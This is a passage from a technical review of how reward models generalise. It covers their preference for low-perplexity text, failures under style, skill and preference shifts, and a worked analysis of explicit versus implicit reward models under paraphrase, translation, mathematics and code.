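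The reward models tended to choose the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one that the base model finds less surprising. Their choices matched this rule on 70 percent of test examples and matched the correct answer on 66 percent. Reward models whose training data followed the rule more closely shared only slightly more of its mistakes (a correlation of 0.2), which is evidence against the explanation that they learned the rule from that data. The researchers suggest instead that features common in pretraining text are easier for a reward model to learn, but they call their evidence for this weak.

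Later work supports the idea that reward models prefer familiar text, but not that this single rule explains their scores. Christian and colleagues found that more common words scored higher in all ten of their reward models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. Common words can hardly be better answers to both questions because of what they mean. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a language model judging answers tended to prefer less surprising ones, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge favoured an English answer more if its rival was in Chinese. Neither study repeated the $100 test, so it is unclear whether current reward models would fail it.

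A preference for familiar text would also matter when a new policy writes the responses, since a good answer in an unfamiliar style could lose points. Fein and colleagues calculated correlations between scores and the styles of particular language models, but these don't show how large this effect is because they don't separate style from quality. Problems may also arise as the policy improves. Clymer and colleagues selected 15 shifts that standard training handled poorly, and one was from judging poor responses to judging good ones.

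A reward model can also fail on a new subject because it lacks the skill to judge it. In Gehrmann's comparison on difficult English-to-Chinese translations, a specialized metric with 550 million parameters picked the better translation 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. Clymer and colleagues tested whether models lacked the skill by training them on up to 650 examples from each new subject. Most models then did nearly perfectly, so they could learn the distinction but hadn't learned it from the original comparisons. The test is imperfect, because the extra examples might teach a new skill or a shortcut.

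### Users who want different things

New groups of annotators can have tastes that the prompt doesn't reveal. An easier case is a prompt that makes the user's wishes clear, as in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 requests, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail, and then wrote a prompt to suit each response. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of "armed robbery", and another asks for an explanation of the term for teenagers at a community workshop.

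Each response is the right choice for one of the four prompts, so a score that ignored the prompt would be right on half of the pairs and would pick the best of four responses 25 percent of the time. The best scalar model, from the Skywork V2 family, was right on 70 percent of the pairs and picked the best of four 49 percent of the time. Its score therefore depends on what users say they want, which is evidence that a fixed bias toward length or formality doesn't fully explain it. But the model still picked a wrong response from the four about half the time, and it ranked all four in the same order across three wordings of the prompt only 58 percent of the time.

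These tests controlled for correctness in mathematics and code, so most of the errors concern style. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and real users may state their wishes less clearly. The benchmark also supports the earlier comparison of explicit and implicit models. An explicit model from the Tülu 3 family was right on 62.7 percent of pairs, compared with 55.4 percent for its implicit counterpart.

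### A worked diagnosis

Accuracies from several shifts are easier to compare as the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

> share kept = (accuracy on new pairs − 50) / (accuracy on original pairs − 50)

For Razin and colleagues' chat-trained models, this gives the following shares. The mathematics row uses RewardMATH because of the formatting problem in the other set.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
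|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 74% | 54% |
| Translated, average of French and Spanish | 61% | 78% |
| Mathematics | 37% | 64% |
| Code | 101% | 226% |

The shares above 100 percent on code mean that the models did better there than on the original pairs, which may simply be harder.

These results are evidence against the idea that the score depends only on particular words. Translation replaces nearly every word, yet the explicit models kept 61 percent of their advantage and the implicit models kept 78 percent. The implicit models lost more from paraphrasing than from translation, the opposite of what we would expect if their scores depended only on vocabulary. Translation usually keeps names, numbers, layout and the order of ideas, so implicit scores may rely on those too. But with only 200 test pairs, the larger loss from paraphrasing could be due to chance.

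Length and format remain possible explanations because GPT-4.1 could reword a response without changing either. The results on reworded text and code support the quality interpretation, but the results on mathematics weaken it. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the mathematics results, since explicit models built from the same language models reached 97 percent on RewardMATH after training on 1,000 of its comparisons, unless they had learned a shortcut specific to that dataset. The rewording results support the annotator interpretation as much as the quality interpretation, because the new pairs keep the old labels. None of these results bear on the forecast interpretation, since every response is finished and nobody recorded what happened afterwards.

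The next test should therefore use paraphrased pairs matched for length and format. If the explicit models still reached about 69 percent, the view that they represent length and format would lose most of its support. Testing whether they represent quality or the annotators' judgement would then require questions that annotators tend to get wrong.
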